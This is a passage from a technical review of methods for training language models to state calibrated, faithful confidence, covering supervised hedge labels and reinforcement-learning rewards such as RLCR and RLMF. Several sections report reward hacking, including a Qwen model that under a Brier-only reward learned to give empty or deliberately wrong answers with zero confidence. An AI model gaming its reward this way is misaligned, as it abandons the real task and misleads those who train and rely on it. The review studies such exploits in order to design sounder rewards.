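FUT is meant to change how a model words its answers without changing which answers it gives. Let *f* be the procedure that adds hedges, and let *n* be a function that reduces any response to its bare answer, so that "It is likely that the bridge opened in 1912" becomes "1912". Adding a hedge doesn't change the bare answer, so *n*(*f*(*y*)) = *n*(*y*) for every response *y*. Each answer therefore has the same total probability among the hedged responses, whose distribution is called the pushforward of the original distribution by *f*, as among the originals. Fine-tuning makes the sampled hedged responses as probable as possible. If the original model answered 1912 seven times in ten, a model that fitted the hedged distribution perfectly would do the same.

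This holds only if the training data keep the answers in their original proportions. Eikema and colleagues also balanced their data across ten levels of confidence, which could change those proportions. If balancing kept one "unlikely" example for every "likely" one, the data would contain equal numbers of 1912 and 1915 answers to the bridge question, and the model would learn to give them equally often. The model that adds the hedges could also change an answer by mistake.

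Eikema and colleagues measured how much training shifted the model's answers. They took 20 answers to each test question from OLMo2 13B, an open model, before training and 20 after, and grouped all 40 by meaning. They then calculated the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match. It was close to the distance between two separate batches from the untrained model. With appended hedges, training shifted the answers less than a change of prompt did. But the grouping was only moderately reliable, so the test could have missed smaller shifts. On ten questions that the researchers also grouped by hand, agreement was 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

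### Results of the training

Eikema and colleagues trained three models on 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of hard factual questions, and tested them on 932 others. Writing the examples took 15 hours and fine-tuning each model took about 2.5 hours on one H100 processor. They used GPT-5 to score the results by cMFG, the faithfulness score averaged over levels of confidence.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for hedges | FUT, woven in | FUT, appended |
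|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

A model could score 0.75 by hedging every answer moderately. OLMo2 13B with woven-in hedges instead called 54% of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible" and 9% "very likely" or "certain". If it had used the same mix of phrases regardless of its confidence, it would have scored about 0.63, taking each phrase at the middle of its range. Its score of 0.78 is therefore decent evidence that the phrases followed its confidence. There is no such evidence for Tülu3 8B with appended hedges, which did no better than the prompt.

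Accuracy fell by between about 0.5 and 3.6 points on PopQA and two other question sets. The drop is larger when measured against the prompt that asks for hedges, which had raised accuracy. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, OLMo2 13B got 48% right with that prompt and 41% after either kind of training.

Faithfulness fell on 94 of the 932 test questions after training with woven-in hedges. The largest drops came where the model was highly consistent but now expressed doubt. With appended hedges, 196 answers scored below 0.5, and the model had called about seven in ten of these "impossible" or "almost impossible".

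The choice of phrases mattered little. A different set of nine hedges gave OLMo2 13B a cMFG of 0.80. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that predicts its confidence as a number, using a small network added to the model, and it scored 0.81. Words scored almost as well as numbers, so most of the remaining error probably comes from estimating the confidence.

It is less clear where the hedge should go. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) compared hedges before, within and after the answer in Google's Gemini 1.0 models, and found that hedges after the answer were the best calibrated. They suggest that an earlier hedge influences which answer the model then gives. Eikema and colleagues found that hedges woven into the answer were more faithful than hedges after it, and suggest that woven-in hedges sound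 more natural and so are easier to learn. Neither group tested its explanation, and they used different models, labels and measures.

Putting the hedge before the answer can lead a model to a worse answer. Suppose a model gives one answer in four samples out of ten and six different answers in the other six. The training set then has four responses that begin "It is somewhat doubtful that" and six that begin "It is impossible that". With greedy decoding, a model that had learned these proportions would start with "It is impossible that" and continue with one of the rare answers, even though its most common answer was a better choice. Appending the hedge avoids this because the model generates the answer first. OLMo2 13B was slightly more accurate with appended hedges on PopQA, 23.1% against 21.9%, but not on the other two sets of questions.

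### Correcting the labels against known answers

A developer who wants calibration can correct the sample frequencies before training on them. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) samples at least 100 answers to each question, groups them, and checks them against an answer key. It then uses isotonic regression to fit a curve from frequency to accuracy that never slopes downward. If answers that make up 70% of the samples are right only half the time, the curve maps 0.7 to 0.5. Each corrected value falls into one of five equal ranges, labeled from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and the training example includes that label with the answer.

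For the bridge, the FUT label for 1912 would be "likely" and the corrected label "medium confidence", which is better calibrated but less faithful.

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on questions about social situations, reached an AUROC of 0.784 with corrected labels and 0.680 with raw ones. Grouping 20 fresh samples by meaning for each question gave 0.601. The correction curve never slopes downward, so it cannot put a less frequent answer above a more frequent one, and the gain likely comes from how the correction changes the division of answers into five ranges. If an overconfident model gives most of its answers in over 80% of samples, nearly all the raw labels are "very high confidence", and the correction spreads them out.

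The answer key has to cover questions that the model hasn't already trained on, because its accuracy on questions it has seen is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. When Hager and colleagues tested FLAN-T5, an older model whose training had included their questions, the correction lowered AUROC from 0.883 to 0.873.

Other groups estimate confidence differently. Chaudhry and colleagues ask the model whether its own answer is true or false and use the probability it assigns to "True", again adjusted by isotonic regression. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses ten answers per question to compute semantic uncertainty, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A stronger model then writes sentences that express the matching level of confidence.

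Uncertainty-aware instruction tuning, which a different Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses SAR, the measure based on token probabilities and the relevance of each token. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023), which introduced SAR, reports an AUROC of 0.750 with only five samples per question and better results with more, so SAR can provide labels with little compute. But SAR does not measure the share of samples that agree with an answer, so a model could learn to reproduce SAR scores accurately and still be unfaithful as measured by cMFG.

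Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared three kinds of label under otherwise identical training. They sampled 20 responses per question from Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. The first version labelled each response with how often its answer appeared among the 20, the second with the model's accuracy on that question, and the third with a probe's estimate of whether the answer was correct. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. On trivia questions, the original model had an ECE of 0.178. Training lowered it to 0.063 with frequency labels, 0.093 with accuracy labels and 0.024 with probe labels.

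The accuracy labels did worst even though they were closer than the probe's labels to the model's true accuracy on each question. Xi and colleagues think this is because the probe's estimate comes from information already inside the model, so the model can learn to report it. Accuracy also varies for reasons that the model's activations don't reflect, and the model can only memorise that variation. If they are right, the most accurate label is not always the best to train on.

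Frequency labels failed on the 13.4% of questions where the average probe score was far above the frequency of the answer. On these questions, frequency understated accuracy by 0.38, and the model trained on frequency labels made the same error. The labels are wrong only if the aim is calibration. If the answers were grouped correctly by meaning, the labels still match how often the model gives each answer.

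None of the three labels identifies errors that the model makes consistently. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, Xi and colleagues looked at questions where the model chose the same wrong option regardless of the order of the options. Confidence on these questions was between 0.65 and 0.89 for every source, including the probe, at 0.67.

### How many samples, and at what temperature

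Ten samples give only a rough label. If an answer's true share is 0.7, comparing it with the nine others estimates that share with a standard error of 0.15, which falls to about 0.05 with 100 samples and about 0.014 with 1,000. With ten samples, the answer gets the right hedge under the FUT table, "likely", 44% of the time. It gets a stronger hedge 46% of the time, including "certain" 4% of the time, and a weaker one 10% of the time. An answer with a true share of 0.9 gets "certain" 39% of the time.

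Training can tolerate much of this noise. The errors aren't biased in either direction, so a model that learns a general pattern from thousands of questions will average them out. Xi and colleagues found indirect evidence that noise is not the main problem. Accuracy labels did worse than probe labels on unfamiliar data, and 92% of one part of that gap came from questions the model almost never got right. Sampling noise is small for those questions and largest for questions the model gets right about half the time.

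Hager and colleagues found that too few samples hurt performance noticeably, but that the gains shrank with more samples, and they saw little reason to go beyond 1,000. Even 100 samples per question take a lot of compute. For the 20,000 questions about social situations, sampling took 350 hours on A100 processors, while fine-tuning took three hours on two of them. With a fixed compute budget, it is probably better to use more questions with ten samples each than to take more samples per question, although none of these studies compares the two directly.

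Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1, the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Below 1 it favours the likeliest tokens, and above 1 it evens out the probabilities. Changing the temperature therefore changes the confidence label. Suppose the model is choosing between 1912 and 1915, and gives the last digit a probability of 0.7 of being 2 and 0.3 of being 5. It would answer 1912 in 77% of samples at a temperature of 0.7, and in 64% at 1.5. At zero, which is greedy decoding, it would always answer 1912, and the label would be "certain".

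Eikema and colleagues sampled without adjusting the temperature because they wanted labels that reflect the model's own probabilities. Xi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.5 because earlier research had found that training on a model's own outputs works better at high temperatures, but the gain in their test was within the margin of error. Either choice is acceptable, but a developer has to know which temperature the confidence refers to. A model trained on labels produced at 1.5 will sound too doubtful to someone who tests its consistency at 0.7.

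### Which answers to keep

FUT trains the model on every sampled answer. Keeping only the most frequent answer would make the labels inaccurate. If the only training example for the bridge question were "It is likely that the bridge opened in 1912", the model would learn to answer 1912 every time. Its intrinsic confidence would then rise toward 1, and "likely" would no longer describe it accurately.

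Keeping only correct answers can do more damage. Cacioli (2026) found this in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the confidence label by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The original, preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the model's most frequent answer was correct, which left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high labels. The trained model stated high confidence on almost every question, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

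Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with the same labels in random order reached only 0.501, so the gain did not come from learning the format. The second run was not part of the registered plan and used a single small model. Still, the explanation for the failure is convincing, since a model can't learn when to express doubt from examples that contain almost none.

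The model's stated confidence was still crude. It almost always stated either 5% or 95%, because its labels were based on ten answers per question, and for 85% of the questions it had got either all ten right or none. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5%, and 77% of the time when it stated 95%.

Developers can limit this by balancing the labels. Eikema and colleagues spread their examples over ten levels of confidence, and Chaudhry and colleagues capped the number of examples at each level. But a model trained on as many examples at 50% as at 95% may use the middle of the scale too often if its real answers are mostly at the extremes.

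It is unclear how wrong answers in the training data affect accuracy. When Hager and colleagues trained a small model with up to three wrong answers per question, AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.757 but accuracy fell from 53% to 45%, so they recommend adding few. Chaudhry and colleagues saw no significant difference when they filtered out wrong answers. In Cacioli's experiment, accuracy fell by about 7.5 points with or without the wrong answers, so they can't have been the main cause there.

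### Examples that contain reasoning

When a reasoning model states its confidence in the middle of its reasoning, changing only the final number makes the example contradict itself. In an example from Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B was asked to name the first UK city to be a European City of Culture. It wrongly answered York and gave its confidence as 85, both in its reasoning and at the end. The probe gave 0.665, so the researchers changed both numbers to 66 and left everything else unchanged. They then used a second model to filter out examples whose wording no longer matched the new number, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35.

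Xi and colleagues compared their method with ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains only the final number. Among responses that also stated a confidence in the reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases with ConfTuner and 0.1% with their method. Changing the numbers produced the calibration. When they trained on the model's own responses with the original numbers left in, ECE on trivia questions fell only from 0.178 to 0.159.

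## Rewarding accurate confidence statements with reinforcement learning

A developer writing a supervised example has to decide in advance what confidence the answer deserves. Reinforcement learning removes that step. The model gives an answer and a numerical confidence, a program checks the answer, and a formula computes a score from the confidence and the result of the check. Most of this work scores confidence against correctness, which trains calibration, while a smaller and newer part scores it against the model's other samples, which trains faithfulness.

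### The Brier penalty and the deliberate wrong answer

Suppose a model states confidence *q* in an answer that is right with probability *p*. The Brier penalty, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. On average it comes to

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. The model gets the lowest average penalty by stating its true chance of being right, so the Brier penalty is a proper scoring rule. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between *q* and the outcome, a model with *p* = 0.6 would get an average penalty of 0.48 by stating 0.6 and only 0.40 by stating 1. It would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

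The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), is a problem because it lowers the model's score for being unsure, even when the model reports its doubt accurately. An honest attempt with *p* = *q* = 0.6 scores −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with *q* = 0 scores 0, the best possible score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model will learn this exploit. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had reached 63% accuracy through reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then trained it further with the Brier penalty as its only reward. Accuracy fell to 0% as the model came to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00.

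### A point for being right

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to add one point for a correct answer. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² = 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong one earns −*q*². The average reward is

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

When *q* = *p*, the expected reward is *p*². The honest attempt, with a 0.6 chance of being right, now gets 0.36 on average, while the deliberate wrong answer still gets 0. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

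*q* is like the size of a bet. At *q* = 1, the model gains a point if its answer is right and loses a point if it is wrong. At *q* = 0.5, it gains 0.75 or loses 0.25, and at *q* = 0 it gains or loses nothing.

The size of the bonus matters too. If a right answer earned half a point instead of one, an honest attempt would average 0.5*p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. The model would then score higher by deliberately failing every question it expected to get wrong. One point is the smallest bonus that removes this incentive for every value of *p*.

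The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score, ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, is also proper. But with a one-point bonus for a right answer, an honest attempt with a 0.6 chance of success averages 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07, while deliberately answering wrong with zero confidence scores 0. Deliberate failure scores higher for any *p* below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus fixes any proper scoring rule whose penalties are bounded, but that no finite bonus fully fixes the logarithmic score, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. With a five-point bonus, however, deliberate failure scores higher only when *p* is below about 2%.

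In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed it to output −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. After training with the logarithmic reward, it output −1 nearly every time and its accuracy was 0%. After training with the Brier reward, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

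On HotpotQA the logarithmic version didn't collapse, reaching 59.5% accuracy compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues suspect that whether the exploit appears depends on the data and model size. The prompts probably matter too. The toy prompt described the exploit explicitly, while on HotpotQA the model would have had to find it by chance, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally.

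### How the reward changes the model

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same question, and GRPO makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. Here is a group of four responses under the RLCR reward, with an average reward of 0.23.

| Response | Reward | Difference from average |
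|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.76 |
| Right, confidence 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.52 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.04 |
| Wrong, confidence 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.24 |

A confident error gives by far the strongest training signal. But no single response teaches the model to say 0.6, because higher stated confidence always raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. The model learns the accurate number only as an average over many responses that it can't tell apart in advance.

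This makes the training signal noisy. If *p* is 0.6, stating 0.7 lowers the average reward by only 0.01, while the reward for stating 0.6 is 0.84 when the answer is correct and −0.36 when it is wrong. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and used batches of 2,048.

### Training answers and confidence together

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed to answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so low confidence was often justified. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence from 0 to 1. They compared RLCR with ordinary training for correctness, and with a second model of the same size trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The last three columns show averages over six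 other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other data | ECE, other data | AUROC, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
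| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 0.9 and 1, and on unfamiliar data it was worse calibrated than before training. RLCR reduced accuracy by about a point on HotpotQA but did not reduce it elsewhere. Its expected calibration error on other data is still large, at 0.21.

The results vary with the task and the model. In training on mathematics problems, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate model did equally well on ECE and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

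The written analysis helped less than the reward did. When the model trained with that reward skipped the analysis, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and responses were less than half as long. Adding an analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered ECE just from 0.37 to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences were consistent with each other. If a question has one right answer, the confidences a model gives to different answers should add up to no more than 1. The totals stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but went above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, so the model sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers.

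### Fixing the answer before scoring the confidence

Another way to remove the incentive for deliberate wrong answers is to keep training from changing the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first, then treated that answer as part of the prompt and trained only the confidence that followed, a whole number from 0 to 10. This let them safely use the logarithmic score as the reward. To keep the penalty finite, they treated confidences below 0.001 as 0.001 and limited the top of the scale in the same way.

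They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Measuring agreement among ten sampled answers gave a lower AUROC of 0.821, even though the trained model used only one response. The trained model can do better because its reward depends on correctness. If some of the wrong answers it gives consistently have something in common, it can learn to state low confidence in them, whereas agreement among samples would miss these errors because the answer never changes.

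A probe of the model's internal activations did slightly better than the rewarded model on ECE (0.019) but worse on AUROC (0.817). On medical exam questions, which neither had trained on, the rewarded model had a lower ECE than the probe (0.115 versus 0.210), and the model's ECE before training was 0.448. On common-sense questions, the reward did not improve ECE (0.282 before, 0.293 after), although AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639.

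Damani and colleagues tried something similar with the Brier penalty, applying it only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, far below RLCR's 0.69. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other. They also suggest that their starting model, which had already gone through one round of reinforcement learning, may have been a poor base for a second.

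### Flagging doubt during the reasoning

A confidence score given at the end of a response comes too late to help the model correct a mistake in its reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a score with a marker, `<uncertain>`, that the model writes during its reasoning whenever a step looks unreliable. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models for both methods.

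For the final score they used the RLCR reward, which is 2*q* − *q*² for right answers and −*q*² for wrong ones. On five sets of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.357 to 0.036, and the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. The middle of the scale remained unreliable, since only 38% of the model's sampled answers were right on questions where it stated a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7.

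The marker has a different reward.

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

If the model is right with probability *p*, it averages 7*p* − 2 points without the marker and 3.5*p* with it, so using the marker scores higher on average when *p* is below about 57%. An earlier version gave 1 point for a right answer with the marker and −1 for a wrong one without it, which put the threshold at 20%. The model trained on that version used the marker in 40% of responses and flagged 61% of its errors. With the final reward, it used the marker in 58% of responses and flagged 76% of its errors. Developers can set how much doubt the marker indicates by changing the four reward values.

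Across six datasets, the model's average accuracy rose from 18% to 29%. Some of that gain probably comes from formatting, because the share of responses with a proper final answer rose from 59% to nearly 100%. Guo and colleagues' averages also imply that the model flagged about 82% of its wrong responses with the marker, up from 46%, but also wrongly flagged about 36% of its right ones, up from 3%.

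Guo and colleagues used each signal to decide when to look up documents before answering again. Without lookups, the untrained model gave exactly the right answer to 25.9% of questions, and looking up documents every time raised this to 28.4%. The model with the final score reached 41.6% while looking up documents for 48% of questions, and the model with the marker reached 40.9% with lookups for 61%. The marker had no overall advantage, though it did slightly better on two of the five datasets. Its main use would be in systems that can step in before the model has finished.

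### Rewarding agreement with the model's own samples

All the rewards described so far require knowing whether the answer is right. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) replaces that yes-or-no outcome with a target computed in advance from repeated sampling.

1. Sample several answers to each question and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
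2. Compute an entropy from the similarities between embeddings. It is low when the answers mean the same and high when they are scattered.
3. Fit a curve from entropy to the chance of error, using held-out questions with known answers.
4. Train the model to state that chance for an answer it has already given. The reward is 1 minus the gap between the stated number and the target, and all gaps below 0.05 count as 0.05.

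They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18,000 factual questions and tested it on similar questions and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| | ECE, factual | AUROC, factual | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward on confidence only | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Reward for matching the entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

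Models trained with the two rewards distinguish right from wrong answers about equally well, but the entropy target gives much better calibration. This may be because the Brier reward is noisier. In the Brier version, all 16 responses in a group are about the same fixed answer, so the highest confidence earns the most reward if that answer is right, and the lowest does if it is wrong. Every group therefore pushes the model's confidence toward 0 or 1, and only averaging over many questions counteracts this. The entropy target instead gives the model a specific confidence to aim for in each group. The comparison covers only one model and one unfamiliar dataset.

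This reward produces only partly faithful statements. The fitted curve moves the numbers toward the model's accuracy, as Hager and colleagues' correction of training labels does. The target is also the same for every answer to a question. In the bridge example, 1912 and 1915 would get the same target, although the model's intrinsic confidence is 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, a June 2026 paper from Yale and Google Research, rewards faithfulness directly. The model attaches a score to each sentence, and the reward is higher when that score is close to the model's intrinsic confidence in it. GRPO already samples a group of responses, which can also be used to estimate that confidence.

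A model could exploit a reward for faithfulness alone by answering "unknown" to every question with full confidence, since its answers would be perfectly consistent and therefore perfectly faithful. The full reward therefore also includes terms for correctness, calibration and format.

The method, RLMF, is named for its main novelty, a second layer of self-assessment in which the model also predicts what share of its sentence scores are faithful to within a set tolerance. Let *Z* be 1 minus the squared error of that prediction. If a response is more faithful than the group's average, the algorithm multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. A model that predicts 0.5 when the true share is 0.9 gets a *Z* of 0.84, so the multiplier is 1.84, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. Because even a mediocre prediction nearly doubles this part of the advantage, some of the benefit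 may come from the extra weight on faithful responses rather than from the self-assessment.

The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. The table gives average faithfulness by the revised cMFG.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MetaFaith prompts | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Same reward, without self-assessment | 0.77 | 0.51 |
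| RLMF | 0.84 | 0.83 |

A model could score 0.75 or more by always stating the same middling confidence, and RLMF's scores are only moderately higher, so the averages alone are weak evidence. The paper's PopQA plots are more convincing because they show stated confidence following intrinsic confidence at every level, including the low levels where FUT does poorly.

RLMF was also sensitive to the choice of training questions. The researchers had the model rate how faithful its own hedging was on each candidate question, then trained it on the 1,000 highest-rated and 1,000 lowest-rated questions. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 57%. Training on random questions instead gave a faithfulness of 0.76 and reduced accuracy to 23%, so including a correctness term in the reward evidently doesn't guarantee that the model stays accurate.

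The reward in RLMF doesn't affect the wording of hedges, because another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, turns the confidence scores into phrases afterwards. Faithfulness stays at 0.82 and 0.83 after this step. The researchers separated the two steps because reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat a few phrases, which the faithfulness measure doesn't penalise. Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to FUT's in at least 95% of comparisons for naturalness, variety, helpfulness and fit to the context.

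### Long answers

A paragraph makes many claims and may express uncertainty anywhere, so there is no single *q* to score. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li et al., 2024) proposes scoring what a reader would conclude from the paragraph. It defines a model as calibrated if its text lets the reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

They first taught Llama 2 7B to express confidence at all. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic and had a stronger model merge them into one, with each claim's confidence based on how often it appeared. They then fine-tuned Llama on these summaries. Reinforcement learning followed:

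1. Take a question with a known answer, such as which band sang a certain song, and turn it into a request for a paragraph.
2. Have the model write the paragraph without seeing the known answer.
3. Give the paragraph and the original question to a reader, which assigns a probability to each possible answer.
4. Reward the model with the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer.

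A human reader would be far too slow for this, so Band and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate one.

In their illustration, a medical note gives a 75% chance that a patient is out of condition and a 25% chance of asthma. If those chances are right and the reader adopts them, the average reward is about −0.56. A note that leaves the reader 99% sure of the first diagnosis averages −1.16, and one that leaves the reader evenly split averages −0.69. Deliberate errors don't raise the reward here, even though the score is logarithmic and has no bonus for correctness. In the short-answer setting, the model chooses the answer it is judged on, so it can score well by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating low confidence in it. Here the trainer chooses the question, and a useless paragraph lowers the reward because it leaves the reader unsure of the answer.

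Band and colleagues report that, in both human and automated evaluations, their model was significantly better calibrated than versions fine-tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies. However, the reward depends on the artificial reader, so a model could learn phrasings that inform this reader better than they inform people. The reward is also coarse, because it scores a whole paragraph on one question and gives no separate feedback on claims unrelated to that question.

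Later work mostly scores smaller units of text. *LoVeC* (2025) has the model give a confidence for each statement in a long answer, checks each statement against facts, and applies a logarithmic reward, with added terms for format and informativeness. RLMF also scores each sentence, but against the model's own samples. Its faithfulness term therefore doesn't require fact-checking every sentence, but it can't detect errors the model makes consistently.

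For agents, which take many steps to complete a task, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies a Brier reward to a confidence stated at each step. It also adds a bonus of 4*c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the stated confidence, to stop the numbers from collapsing to 0 or 1. The bonus is largest at *c* = 0.5, so it pulls confidence toward that value. With a weight of 0.1, for example, stating about 0.79 would give the highest expected reward when the true chance is 0.9. The bonus therefore makes the numbers more varied but somewhat less accurate, and according to the paper it also reduces ranking quality to some extent.

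### When rewards are worth the cost

The case for adding a Brier term to the reward is strongest when a model will go through reinforcement learning anyway. Training for correctness alone left Damani and colleagues' model more overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and adding the term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. The term requires only an extra line of arithmetic and a longer response. The reward also stays current as the model's accuracy improves, while a fixed set of supervised labels goes out of date.

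If no such training is planned, the choice between supervised examples and rewards is closer. Supervised examples can match rewards on familiar questions. Xi and colleagues reached an ECE of 0.024 on trivia by fine-tuning on labels from a probe, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues reached 0.023 with rewards, though with a different model. Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same model. Training on two kinds of supervised confidence labels lowered the share of exactly right answers from 24.5% to 21.1% and 22.4%, with ECEs of 0.226 and 0.204. Training with the reward raised the share to 27.4%, with an ECE of 0.036. This result favours rewards, but neither kind of label was as good as the probe labels Xi and colleagues used.

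Computing time doesn't clearly favor either reinforcement learning or FUT. Bani-Harouni and colleagues needed seven days per training run on one A40, an older processor, while Jenane and colleagues needed 10 to 14 hours on a single H200, which is close to what FUT takes. A bigger practical difference is that most rewards require thousands of questions whose answers a program can check, which FUT doesn't need at all.

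Rewards are also easier to get wrong than supervised examples. Without self-assessment, the faithfulness reward left Qwen3-8B with a score of 0.51, well below the 0.67 that FUT achieved with supervised training.

Many developers will want both, starting with supervised examples to teach the format and then using a reward to correct the numbers, as Band and colleagues and the RLMF researchers did. But the supervised stage can reduce accuracy on other subjects. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned their mathematics model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before applying RLCR. This raised its AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but lowered its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a warning against this to the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

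## Training a model to say what it is missing

A well-calibrated model can report that a proof is 40% likely to be correct, but a reader can't tell from that number which step to check. *Diagnostic Uncertainty*, a 2025 ICLR workshop paper, trains models to write sentences such as "I don't know how to find the length of side AB." A scoring rule can't grade that sentence because it contains no probability, so the paper uses a resolution test. The sentence passes if telling the model how to find AB improves its answers.

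### When a model counts as uncertain about something

Under the paper's definition, a model is uncertain about X if telling it X significantly improves its responses and if X comes earliest in its reasoning.

The first condition alone would be far too loose. In the triangle problem, ABC has a right angle at B and BC is 8. Suppose the figure also shows a smaller triangle DEC in the corner at C, with DE parallel to AB, DE = 3 and EC = 4. The solution then has three steps.

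1. The two triangles have the same shape, so AB/BC = DE/EC.
2. AB is therefore 8 × 3/4 = 6.
3. The area is ½ × 8 × 6 = 24.

If the model gets stuck at step 1, telling it any of these steps would improve its answers, and step 3 would improve them most because it contains the answer. Choosing the X that helps most would therefore produce "I don't know what the area is", and a similar sentence would work for every problem. Requiring the earliest X instead picks step 1, where the trouble starts, so a reader learns that the work before that point is probably sound and that everything after it is in doubt.

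"Earliest" is hard to apply. General facts about parallel lines come before step 1 and might help a little, so the choice depends on how large an improvement must be to count. If one attempt uses similar triangles and another uses coordinates, the steps have no single order. A model can also have two gaps, with the second appearing only after someone fills the first.

The definition also stretches the word "uncertain". A model that answers 30 every time shows no doubt, but if it switches to 24 when told step 1, the definition counts it as uncertain about how to find AB. "Missing" would be a better word, but the test is useful because it can reveal a consistent error, which repeated sampling can't, by giving the model correct information from outside. However, a model whose attempts all agree will rarely write that it can't find AB, so training has few such descriptions to reinforce.

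### A worked resolution test

Suppose a model answers the triangle problem 20 times, and then another 20 times with step 1 added to the prompt.

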